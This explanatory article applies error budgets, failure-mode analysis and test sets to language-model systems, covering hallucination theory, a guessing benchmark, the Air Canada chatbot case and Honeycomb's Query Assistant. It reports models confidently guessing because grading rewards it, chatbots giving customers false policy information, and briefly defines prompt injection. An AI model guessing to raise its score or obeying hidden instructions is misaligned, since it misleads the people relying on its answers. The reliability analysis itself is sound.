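# Error budgets and failure-mode analysis for systems built on language models

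## What an error budget, a failure-mode analysis and a test set are

Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail, in what ways and with what consequences. Its methods come largely from military hardware and manufacturing, and Google later adapted them for internet services as site reliability engineering (SRE). Engineers who use these methods set a permitted rate of failure, called an error budget. They also fill in a worksheet listing the ways a system can fail, a method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Before each release they run a test set, a collection of tasks with a way to judge the answers.

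These methods were developed for components that mostly behave consistently and usually give some sign when they fail. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text piece by piece from patterns in its training data. It can give different answers to the same question, and a wrong answer looks much like a right one.

### The error budget

An error budget starts with a service level indicator, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes as a carefully defined quantitative measure of some aspect of a service. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends expressing nearly all indicators as the number of good events divided by the number of all events. For a website, that might be the share of requests that got a successful response. The service level objective is the target for the indicator over a stated period, such as 99.9% over four weeks. The error budget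 is one minus the objective, or 0.1% in this example.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) calculates the error budget for a mobile game. If the game receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, an objective of 99.9% successful requests permits 1,000 failures.

Suppose that 0.3% of requests are failing. The burn rate is the observed error rate divided by the error rate the objective permits, so here it is 0.3% divided by 0.1%, or 3. A burn rate of 1 would use up the budget just as the period ends, so a burn rate of 3 uses it up a third of the way through, a little over nine days into the four weeks. If nobody intervenes, the game will end the period with 3,000 failures instead of the 1,000 permitted.

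Teams use burn rate to decide how urgently to react. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives figures for a 99.9% objective over 30 days, under which a total outage uses the whole budget in 43 minutes. Google suggests paging an engineer at once if the service has used 2% of the budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. If it has used 10% in three days, a ticket for the next working day is enough. A steady 0.3% error rate uses about 0.4% of the budget an hour, so it would not page anyone but would produce a ticket after about a day. The method needs a fair amount of traffic to work well. At ten requests an hour, one failed request uses 13.9% of the month's budget, even though it may not indicate a real problem.

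Teams enforce the budget with a policy that lets releases go ahead while some budget remains. Under Thurgood's policy, once a service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts every change except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent class of bug until the service is back within its objective. The team must also write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong, after any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. Halting changes makes sense because they cause roughly 70% of outages, by Thurgood's account.

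Companies tend to reward product developers for shipping quickly and reliability engineers for keeping things stable, so the two groups argue about every launch. Google's *Embracing Risk* presents the error budget as a number both groups agree on beforehand. Developers who see that the budget is nearly gone will ask for more testing themselves, because they don't want to lose their next launch. Google adds that this works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch.

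Google's *Implementing SLOs* argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target. Redundant parts sometimes fail together, so a team can't reach it. Even if a team did, users wouldn't notice, because the phone and the network between them and the service fail more often than the service does. Keeping a perfect record would also mean never changing anything, and engineers who must react to every failure have no time for other work. *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that earns $1 million, with every request worth the same. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, so if the improvement costs more than that, the team should spend the money elsewhere.

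That calculation treats every failure as equal, which Google acknowledges is a limitation. In its example of an application for managing contacts, profile pictures that fail to load are an annoyance. Showing one user's private contacts to another could destroy trust in the product, and Google would take the whole service down to fix it. Both failures could produce the same error count. Because a budget limits only the number of failures, a team needs another method to identify the kinds it cannot tolerate even once.

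### Failure mode and effects analysis

CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, traces the method to a 1949 US military procedure, MIL-P-1629. Ford brought it into the car industry in the mid-1970s. The best-known military version is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The method remained in use after that standard was withdrawn in 1998, a date recorded in Standards.ie's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980).

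The analyst breaks a system into parts, asks how each part could fail, and traces each failure upward to its effect on the whole system. Each failure mode gets a row on a worksheet. Layouts vary, but the columns below are typical. The example entries are for a relief valve on a steam boiler.

| Column | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Relief valve; opens when pressure passes a set limit |
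| Failure mode | Stays shut |
| Cause | Corrosion jams the stem |
| Effect on the part itself | Steam cannot escape |
| Effect one level up | Pressure in the boiler keeps rising |
| Effect on the whole system | Boiler bursts |
| Means of detection | Yearly bench test; no sign in daily running |
| Compensating provision | Second valve; automatic burner cut-off |
| Severity | Catastrophic |

The Department of Defense defined the severity of a failure by the worst injury or damage it could cause, and used four categories from catastrophic to minor. It ranked failure modes by combining severity with frequency, and called the result criticality.

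Manufacturers commonly use a different score, the risk priority number. The team rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection, where 10 means that the team would almost certainly miss it. The risk priority number is the product of the three. If the jammed valve gets 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 7 for detection, it scores 140. A dripping seal rated 3, 8 and 2 scores 48, so the valve comes first. (Multiplying ratings like this has a flaw, which the case of a deleted production database will bring out.)

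A failure-mode analysis doesn't help if it comes too late to affect the design. The Department of Defense conceded that the most common criticism of the analysis was that it seldom improved a design, and blamed analysts who worked in isolation and delivered their results after the decisions had been made. The Reliability Analysis Center, which the department sponsored, recommends in its guide *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) that engineers start the analysis while the design is still a concept and repeat it on any section they redesign.

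### The test set

A regression is a loss of quality caused by a change to the system, and a regression test is meant to catch it before users do. In ordinary software, developers collect hundreds or thousands of test cases, each pairing an input with the output it should produce, and run them all before each release. If a case that passed yesterday fails today, a change has broken something, and the developers delay the release.

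Google's *Implementing SLOs* includes a test of this kind in its worked example, a mobile game in which a program turns raw scores into league tables. The engineers keep a set of hand-picked records with known correct results and check them every time the program runs. The share that comes out right is the indicator for correctness. Google notes that this indicator is meaningful only if the hand-picked records resemble the real ones.

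Ordinary software testing relies on three assumptions so familiar that programmers rarely state them. The first is that running the same case twice gives the same result, so one run is enough. The second is that each case has a right answer that someone can write down in advance. The third is that the system changes only when its own developers change it, so a pass remains valid until they do. Ordinary software sometimes breaks these assumptions. Programmers call a test that passes and fails at random "flaky" and try to repair it, but flakiness is normal when the system contains a language model.

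### What changes when a component is a language model

A language model works on tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is normally somewhat random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Even then, a commercial service often gives different answers to the same request.

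The reason is rounding. Computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

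A model computes each score by adding a long list of numbers, which the chip splits into pieces and adds in parallel. The split can depend on the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that the server processes together to save time, and that size depends on how busy the server is. The same request can therefore involve a different order of additions at noon than at three in the morning, which makes its scores slightly different. This usually doesn't change the answer, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers diverge from there. Operators can run routines that keep the order of additions the same for any batch size, but these are somewhat slower. Customers who rent the model over the internet usually can't choose whether the operator uses them.

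Exact repeatability would be less informative than it seems, because real users phrase the same question differently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists brittleness as a separate failure mode, and one sign of it is a large change in results when someone paraphrases the request.

Whether the system passes a test case is therefore partly a matter of chance. If a system gets each of 200 test cases right 99% of the time, independently, the chance that all 200 pass in one run is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A team that blocks a release on any failure would then block an unchanged system about 87% of the time. If the team tolerates a few failures instead, it may miss a real decline in quality. A drop from 99% to 97% raises the expected number of failures from two to six, and the worse version can still score as well as the better one by chance. Adding cases or running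 each case several times makes such a drop easier to detect. Repeated runs also allow a stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that all of k independent runs succeed.

Repetition helps only if failures are detected, which is a difficulty for error budgets. Every response from a web server carries a numeric status code, such as 200 for success or a number in the 500s for a failure on the server's side. In the *Implementing SLOs* example, only responses in the 500s count against availability, so some failures are missed. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an error, and warns that only an end-to-end test of the system can detect it. A wrong result that arrives without any error signal is called a silent failure. The Department of Defense had a similar concept in 1980, the "undetectable failure", a failure mode that no detection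 method brings to the operator's notice.

In conventional services, silent failures were a secondary concern. *Service Level Objectives* calls correctness worth tracking but "usually not an SRE responsibility", because it tends to be a property of the data rather than of the infrastructure. In a system built on a language model, the infrastructure itself produces wrong answers. Pan and colleagues cite two cases that no status code would have flagged: an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained nonexistent references and a made-up court quotation, apparently produced by AI.

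Counting wrong answers as failures can greatly change how much of an error budget is left. Suppose a service with a 99.9% target handles 1,000,000 requests in a month, of which 400 end in server errors and another 30,000 get fluent, wrong answers. Measured by status codes alone, the indicator is 99.96% and 60% of the budget remains. When wrong answers also count, the indicator falls to 96.96% and the burn rate is about 30.

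So a team should count the wrong answers, and to judge them it needs a grader, which can be a rule, a person or another language model. For outputs with no known answer, Google's *Implementing SLOs* proposes checking a sample with a separate and probably more expensive method, if building one is possible and practical. Such a method can be built for a league table. But two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a summary of a legal dispute is acceptable, and a grader will sometimes be clearly wrong. If it mistakenly fails just 2% of good answers, it will add about 20,000 false failures in a million requests, which is twenty times the entire error budget under a 99.9% objective. A grader like that can still distinguish a good month from a terrible one, but it can't show whether the service has met 99.9%.

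Before a team can identify the grader's mistakes, it has to decide what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. They count it as a success when the system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and declines to answer or passes the case to a person. A product team that looks only at whether the user got a correct answer would score both cases the opposite way. Both choices are defensible, but objectives based on them would not be comparable, even if both were set at 99%.

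A failure-mode worksheet is harder to complete for a language model than for hardware. The Department of Defense said that its 1980 standard did not apply to software. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and the Reliability Analysis Center published tables of how typical components fail. A language model accepts any text and can produce any text, so an analyst cannot finish the list of its failure modes. How often each one occurs also depends on the task and the wording of the request. Pan and colleagues still adapt the method, with a row for unsupported statements, for example, that lists missing citations as the warning sign and a check of the sources as the control. This seems worth doing, because even an incomplete list directs attention to the failures that somebody has thought of.

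Analyzing one part at a time works badly for problems that arise between parts, a weakness CSIRO notes in FMEA generally. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it and does the wrong thing, yet no single component appears to have failed. Such failures are not unique to AI. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, devote a chapter to major outages in which no component fails, and open it with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. Language models make such failures easier to produce because they will turn bad input into confident prose where a stricter program might have stopped with an error.

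Most companies that build on a language model rent it from a supplier, who can replace it, retrain it or change the software that runs it. If a team has used up its error budget and freezes its own releases, the indicator can keep falling because of the supplier's changes. Thurgood's policy lets a team keep releasing features when another team's service caused the failures, but only if the other team has frozen its releases to fix the problem. A manager can insist on such a freeze within one company, but an outside supplier with thousands of customers has no obligation to agree to one.

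Pan and colleagues treat the evidence for a system's reliability as expired once the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change, and they want the affected parts tested again. In 1993 the Reliability Analysis Center asked for the same thing when engineers redesigned a piece of hardware. Unlike those engineers, a team building on a language model may not know that the model has changed.

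If a user's task needs more reliability than a component can provide, Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends using a different component or building defenses around the existing one. This older advice still applies reasonably well to language models. How much defense a model needs depends on whether its errors are a defect that better training will remove or a normal part of the technology.

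## Why language models keep making factual errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for treating at least some of these errors as normal. It proves that a language model that has learned its training text well will state some falsehoods, even if every sentence in that text is true. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a model a hallucination. In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

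The proof is about base models. A base model is the result of pretraining, in which a language model learns to imitate a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and, ideally, doesn't state falsehoods with confidence.

### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging whether a given statement is valid. Anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart therefore also makes a model write false ones.

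Take a finite set of plausible statements and split it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training text contains only valid statements. The judging test draws half its items from the training text and half evenly from E. To use the base model as a judge, count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

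- **err** is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the judging test ("Is-It-Valid") that the model gets wrong.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. Let A be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the gap between the total probability of A under the model and its total probability in the training text.

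The judge is wrong when it rejects a valid statement outside A or accepts an error inside it. Valid statements and errors each make up half the test, so 2 · err_iiv equals the training probability of everything outside A plus the fraction of all errors that lie inside A. Each error inside A has a model probability above 1/|E|, so that fraction can't exceed the probability that the model writes one of them. The training probability outside A differs from the model's by δ. The model's probability outside A covers errors and valid statements, and the latter get at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| together. The model's probabilities of errors inside and outside A add up to err, so 2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the same bound rearranged.

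Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday. Ignoring leap years, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. With no evidence favoring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. A is empty, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

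The bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make it small, because pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave the statements in A too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, so training should make that adjustment. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense, like a weather forecaster whose average predicted chance of rain matches the share of rainy days.

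### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are arbitrary. Nobody can work one out from a person's name, so a model must have seen it. Einstein's appears many times in the training text, while someone else's may appear only in an obituary. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. If the text contains 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. The second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 18% of the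 time. The paper also gives a method that would produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in this case, so the lower bound can't be raised much.

A model could memorize a birthday it has seen once, so the errors fall on people whose birthdays it has never seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how common such people are from the number of birthdays seen only once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. The same reasoning applies to birthdays as long as people ask about them in roughly the proportions in which the training text mentions them.

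Kalai and Vempala had proved a narrower result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out questions and the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that this earlier framework has no notion of truth beyond the source documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper takes the division into valid statements and errors as given.

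Some factual errors have causes other than missing knowledge, and better models do remove some of these. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models process text in tokens, so they don't work directly with letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. But reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as a stranger's birthday.

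### What the proof leaves open

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, so a product built on a language model need not state falsehoods. It gives the example of a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

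The term δ makes this possible. A model that always says "I don't know" puts all its probability on a response that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound drops to around zero or below. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can't be both calibrated and free of errors when some facts are unlearnable. Post-training can move a model away from calibration. In a chart from OpenAI that the paper reprints, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training with reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A deployed model can therefore abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person.

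Kalai and colleagues argue that language models often guess instead of admitting uncertainty because of how benchmarks score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower the score and may raise it. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations, but when a search finds nothing useful, the same grading still rewards a guess.

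This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem. The paper proves that guessing is the best strategy under such grading, but it doesn't measure how much of real models' guessing results from that grading.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to put a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

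At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which seems to be a slip.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 75%, the expected score is 0, the same as for abstaining. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and restores ordinary grading.

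The rule can keep a system within an error budget. If the system's confidence is accurate and it answers only when that confidence is above t, at most 1 − t of its answers will be wrong. A team could guarantee a 99.9% accuracy objective by setting t at 0.999, which corresponds to a penalty of 999 points per wrong answer. The system would then decline many questions that it would have answered correctly. The team therefore needs a second objective for the share of requests that get an answer, because a system could meet the first by never answering.

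All this depends on the system's confidence being accurate. Kalai and colleagues suggest auditing this by asking the model the same questions at several confidence thresholds and comparing how often it answers wrongly at each. The audit doesn't require the model to state a probability.

### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Only an expert would be likely to know the answers. Models get no search or other tools, and are told to answer only if confident and to abstain rather than answer incorrectly.

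Another language model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28 is incorrect, while admitting uncertainty counts as not attempted. The benchmark's hallucination rate is:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right, all of which have correct answers. People often describe it as how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, but that is less exact because lucky guesses count as correct and drop out of the calculation. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, 40 wrong and 10 partially right, and declines 350. Its hallucination rate is 40/400, or 10%, although only 4% of all its responses were wrong.

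In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the benchmark. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the second lowest, 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, even though only Claude Fable 5.2 got a larger share of questions right.

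A model's tendency to guess can also change without much change in what it knows. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest increase in correct answers. (The firm revised the question set in October, so the later 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models have started guessing more again.)

Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The table compares Gemini 4 Carbon with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the most correct answers of any model on the results page. Some figures are back-calculated from published scores, and all are rounded.

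| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect | 5% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score with no penalty (t = 0) | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | 45 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher under ordinary grading, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores much higher if a wrong answer loses three points. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody told the models about a 75% threshold, which might have changed their answers. Still, a team that chose its model by accuracy alone would get more than four times as many wrong answers on questions like these as it would with Gemini 4 Carbon.

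These results are evidence that a deployed model doesn't have to guess. They don't show that a model can avoid errors entirely, since even the lowest rate is above zero. A low rate may also come from too much caution, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Performance on the benchmark has improved quickly, though. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models scored above zero with a penalty of 1, and the best scored 4.8, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth.

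Leaderboards have also started to give some credit for abstaining. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the weights in the firm's overall model ranking, where correct answers on this benchmark count for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. This is roughly the kind of change that Kalai and colleagues wanted, although correct answers still count for twice as much.

### Systems that always contain faults

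Accident researchers reached a similar view of failure without any theorem about language. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Small failures in these systems interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Perrow called such accidents normal because they result from the way the system is built.

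Cook, a physician, makes a related argument about hospitals, transport and power generation in *How Complex Systems Fail*. Cook writes that these systems always contain several flaws. Removing all of them would cost too much, and it is hard to see beforehand which ones will contribute to an accident. The systems keep working because they have backups and people adapt. The essay became popular with reliability engineers. Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009), a blog post about running large websites, says everyone in the industry should have to read it.

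Cook's claims are less precise than the theorem. They give no error rate, and it is hard to say what would disprove the claim that catastrophe is always just around the corner. They are also a weaker reason to accept model errors than they might seem. Cook argues that a single failure isn't enough to cause a catastrophe because complex systems have layers of defense that usually stop it. A chatbot that answers customers directly may have no such layers, so a single false statement could reach a customer who relies on it.

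Cook also warns that new technology meant to prevent frequent, minor failures can create rare, much larger ones. This might happen in customer service, where a call-center employee who misunderstands the refund policy misleads only the customers they speak to, while a chatbot with the same misunderstanding could mislead everyone who asks.

### Getting used to warning signs

The main objection to treating error as normal is that people stop worrying about it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance and used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed and seven people died.

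The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to language models in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger complains that companies are gradually coming to rely too much on the output of inherently unreliable models, especially in agents, which can act on a mistake as well as state it. In a commentary of the same title, Willison (2025) also worries about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Willison wonders whether anyone will care about such attacks until one causes a famous financial disaster.

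Supporters of error budgets can reply that a budget differs from tolerance because it has a limit and a consequence. The team chooses the limit before failures happen, and under a policy like Thurgood's it stops releasing features when it exceeds that limit. An organization drifting into deviance has no point at which it must stop.

This reply is partly right, but NASA had limits too. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that managers had placed a formal launch constraint on the shuttle because of the seals and had then regularly waived it. An error budget offers little protection if the team raises the limit or grants itself an exception each time it exceeds the budget, and even less if nobody counts the wrong answers. Rehberger's objection therefore seems right about teams that only say that models make mistakes, and much less so about teams that measure the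 mistakes and stop when they exceed the budget.

### Liability for an expected error

Even a team that stays within its error budget may owe something to the people who got wrong answers. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced rate after traveling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 in total and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

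Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

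The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. An engineer filling in a failure-mode worksheet might have listed that link as a compensating provision. The tribunal gave the link no weight because it saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so *Moffatt v. Air Canada* may not have involved a language model. It was also a small claim, and the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of the law. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. The airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and the tribunal didn't ask how many other customers had received correct answers.

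The standard of reasonable care allows a company to defend itself. Error budget records might help its defense by showing that the company measured wrong answers and acted on them. They might also hurt its defense if they showed that the company expected to mislead a certain number of customers each month and had no plan to compensate them.

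## Honeycomb's error budget for a query-writing feature

Honeycomb sells a tool that engineers use to find out what their software is doing. Customers' programs send it records of the requests they handle, and engineers query those records to investigate problems. In May 2023 the company released Query Assistant, which uses a language model to turn a question in plain English into a query. Honeycomb gave the feature an error budget at release and published the details, making it a useful early example of how a team chose the numbers.

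Honeycomb's *All the Hard Stuff Nobody Talks About when Building Products with LLMs* explains how the feature works. A user types a question such as "Which service has the highest latency?" Honeycomb's software combines the question with a description of the query language, several example queries and the column names in the customer's data. It sends all this to a model (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time), which returns a query in JSON. The software parses the reply, corrects some kinds of mistakes and runs the query. The user sees the results and the query, which they can edit.

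### The indicator and the target

Honeycomb's *Improving LLMs in Production With Observability* (2023) counts a request as a failure if anything goes wrong in calling OpenAI, parsing the reply or running the query. The target was a 75% success rate over seven days. The team got a Slack message when the error budget was four hours from running out.

A 75% target is very low for a web service. The table compares it with stricter targets, assuming steady traffic and a full error budget when the outage starts.

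| Target over seven days | Failures permitted in 10,000 requests | Time for a total outage to use the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,500 | 42 hours |
| 80% | 2,000 | 34 hours |
| 95% | 500 | 8.4 hours |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 minutes |

In practice the budget would run out sooner, because Honeycomb calculates it over a rolling window and the past week's ordinary failures have already used part of it. If the target is 75% and 20% of requests normally fail, a total outage uses up the remaining budget in about 10.5 hours. A four-hour warning comes about 6.5 hours into the outage.

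That would be far too slow for a payment system, but it suits an experimental feature that users can do without. Honeycomb advises against waking anyone up over problems like these, because the model's supplier may be short of capacity, which the team can't fix, and a single user trying to trick the model can cause a burst of errors.

### Repairing malformed queries

For each failure, the team recorded what the user typed, what the model returned and the error message. Together, these showed that different failures needed different fixes. Some queries sorted the results by a calculation they didn't contain, which the team could prevent with a better prompt or repair by removing the sorting. Others were cut off because the model had included so many calculations that it hit the 150-token limit. Sometimes the model asked for a sum without naming a column to add up, which the team couldn't easily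 repair because it didn't know which column the user wanted.

The engineers then spent a few weeks writing code to repair predictable mistakes. For example, the model sometimes gave a column to COUNT, an operation that doesn't take one, so the code deleted the column and ran the rest of the query. After a first round of fixes, the team raised the target to 80%.

Honeycomb reported that the feature's success rate was "up nearly 15%" since launch, which could mean 15 percentage points or a relative increase of 15%. In the same post, Honeycomb said the feature had used over half of its error budget under the 80% target, so between 10% and 20% of requests were failing. If the gain was in percentage points, the success rate at launch was roughly 65% to 75%, and the feature may have missed its first target. If the gain was relative, the success rate at launch was roughly 70% to 78%.

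Later figures suggest that the improvement was real and continued. In Conf42's *Leveraging SRE and Observability Techniques for the Wild World* (2023), a talk given about six months after release, Honeycomb's chief executive, Christine Yen, put the success rate closer to 95%. In Stytch's *Agent ready episode 6 with Honeycomb* (2025), Honeycomb's Jessica Kerr opened the feature's live dashboard, which showed an error rate of about 3% to 5%. By then the feature used a newer model, GPT-4o mini, so we can't credit the repairs with all of the improvement.

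The COUNT mistake came up again in that interview. Honeycomb had since built an interface that let customers' AI agents run queries, and the agents' most common error was giving COUNT a column. The product lead planned to fix it by ignoring the column.

### Queries that run but answer the wrong question

The indicator has a serious gap because it counts any query that runs as a success, even if the query answers a different question from the one the user asked.

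hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, by a consultant who worked on Query Assistant, gives an example. A user asks for the slowest trace, meaning the record of the request that took longest. The model writes a valid query for the maximum duration but doesn't group the results by trace. The user gets a chart of the longest durations over time and still doesn't know which request was slow. On Honeycomb's indicator, this is a success.

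The repairs can widen the gap. Suppose someone asks how many customers saw an error, and the model writes a COUNT of the customer column, which was probably meant to count different customers. If the repair removes the column, the query counts events instead, and one customer who saw 500 errors adds 500 to the total. The repair raises the success rate, but it turns a visible failure into a silent one.

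The indicator also rewards guessing, much like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized. Some users typed only "slow". If the model replies that it doesn't know what they mean, the reply contains no query and counts as a failure, whereas almost any valid query counts as a success. Honeycomb chose to have the model guess because it believed that showing something is better than showing nothing. In testing, one prompt that told the model to reason step by step reliably produced no query for vague questions, and the company considered that a defect. Guessing is reasonable as long as users can see that the query is a guess and can change it.

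Honeycomb also asked users after each query whether they had got what they wanted, with buttons for "yes", "no" and "not sure". On the dashboard that Kerr showed to Stytch in 2025, only about 29% of these responses were positive, although at least 95% of requests completed without an error. The 29% is probably too pessimistic, because unhappy users are more likely to press a button, but the difference is still too large to ignore.

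A model acting as grader can examine queries whose users gave no feedback. The consultant built one for Query Assistant and compared its verdicts with those of a Honeycomb expert, Phillip Carter. After three rounds of changes to the grader's prompt, the two agreed more than 90% of the time, according to hamel.dev. Carter judged about half the queries in the sample to be bad, which makes the agreement more informative. If 95% of the queries had been good, a grader that approved everything would have agreed with him 95% of the time. The share of bad queries isn't an estimate of how often the feature failed, because the article doesn't describe how the sample was chosen.

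Honeycomb's *So We Shipped an AI Product. Did it Work?* (2023) goes too far in arguing that a team can't write ordinary regression tests for a language model and needs something like a service level objective instead. A fixed set of questions and a grader like the one above would make a good regression test. It could catch a bad change before release, whereas a service level objective catches the change only after users have run into it.

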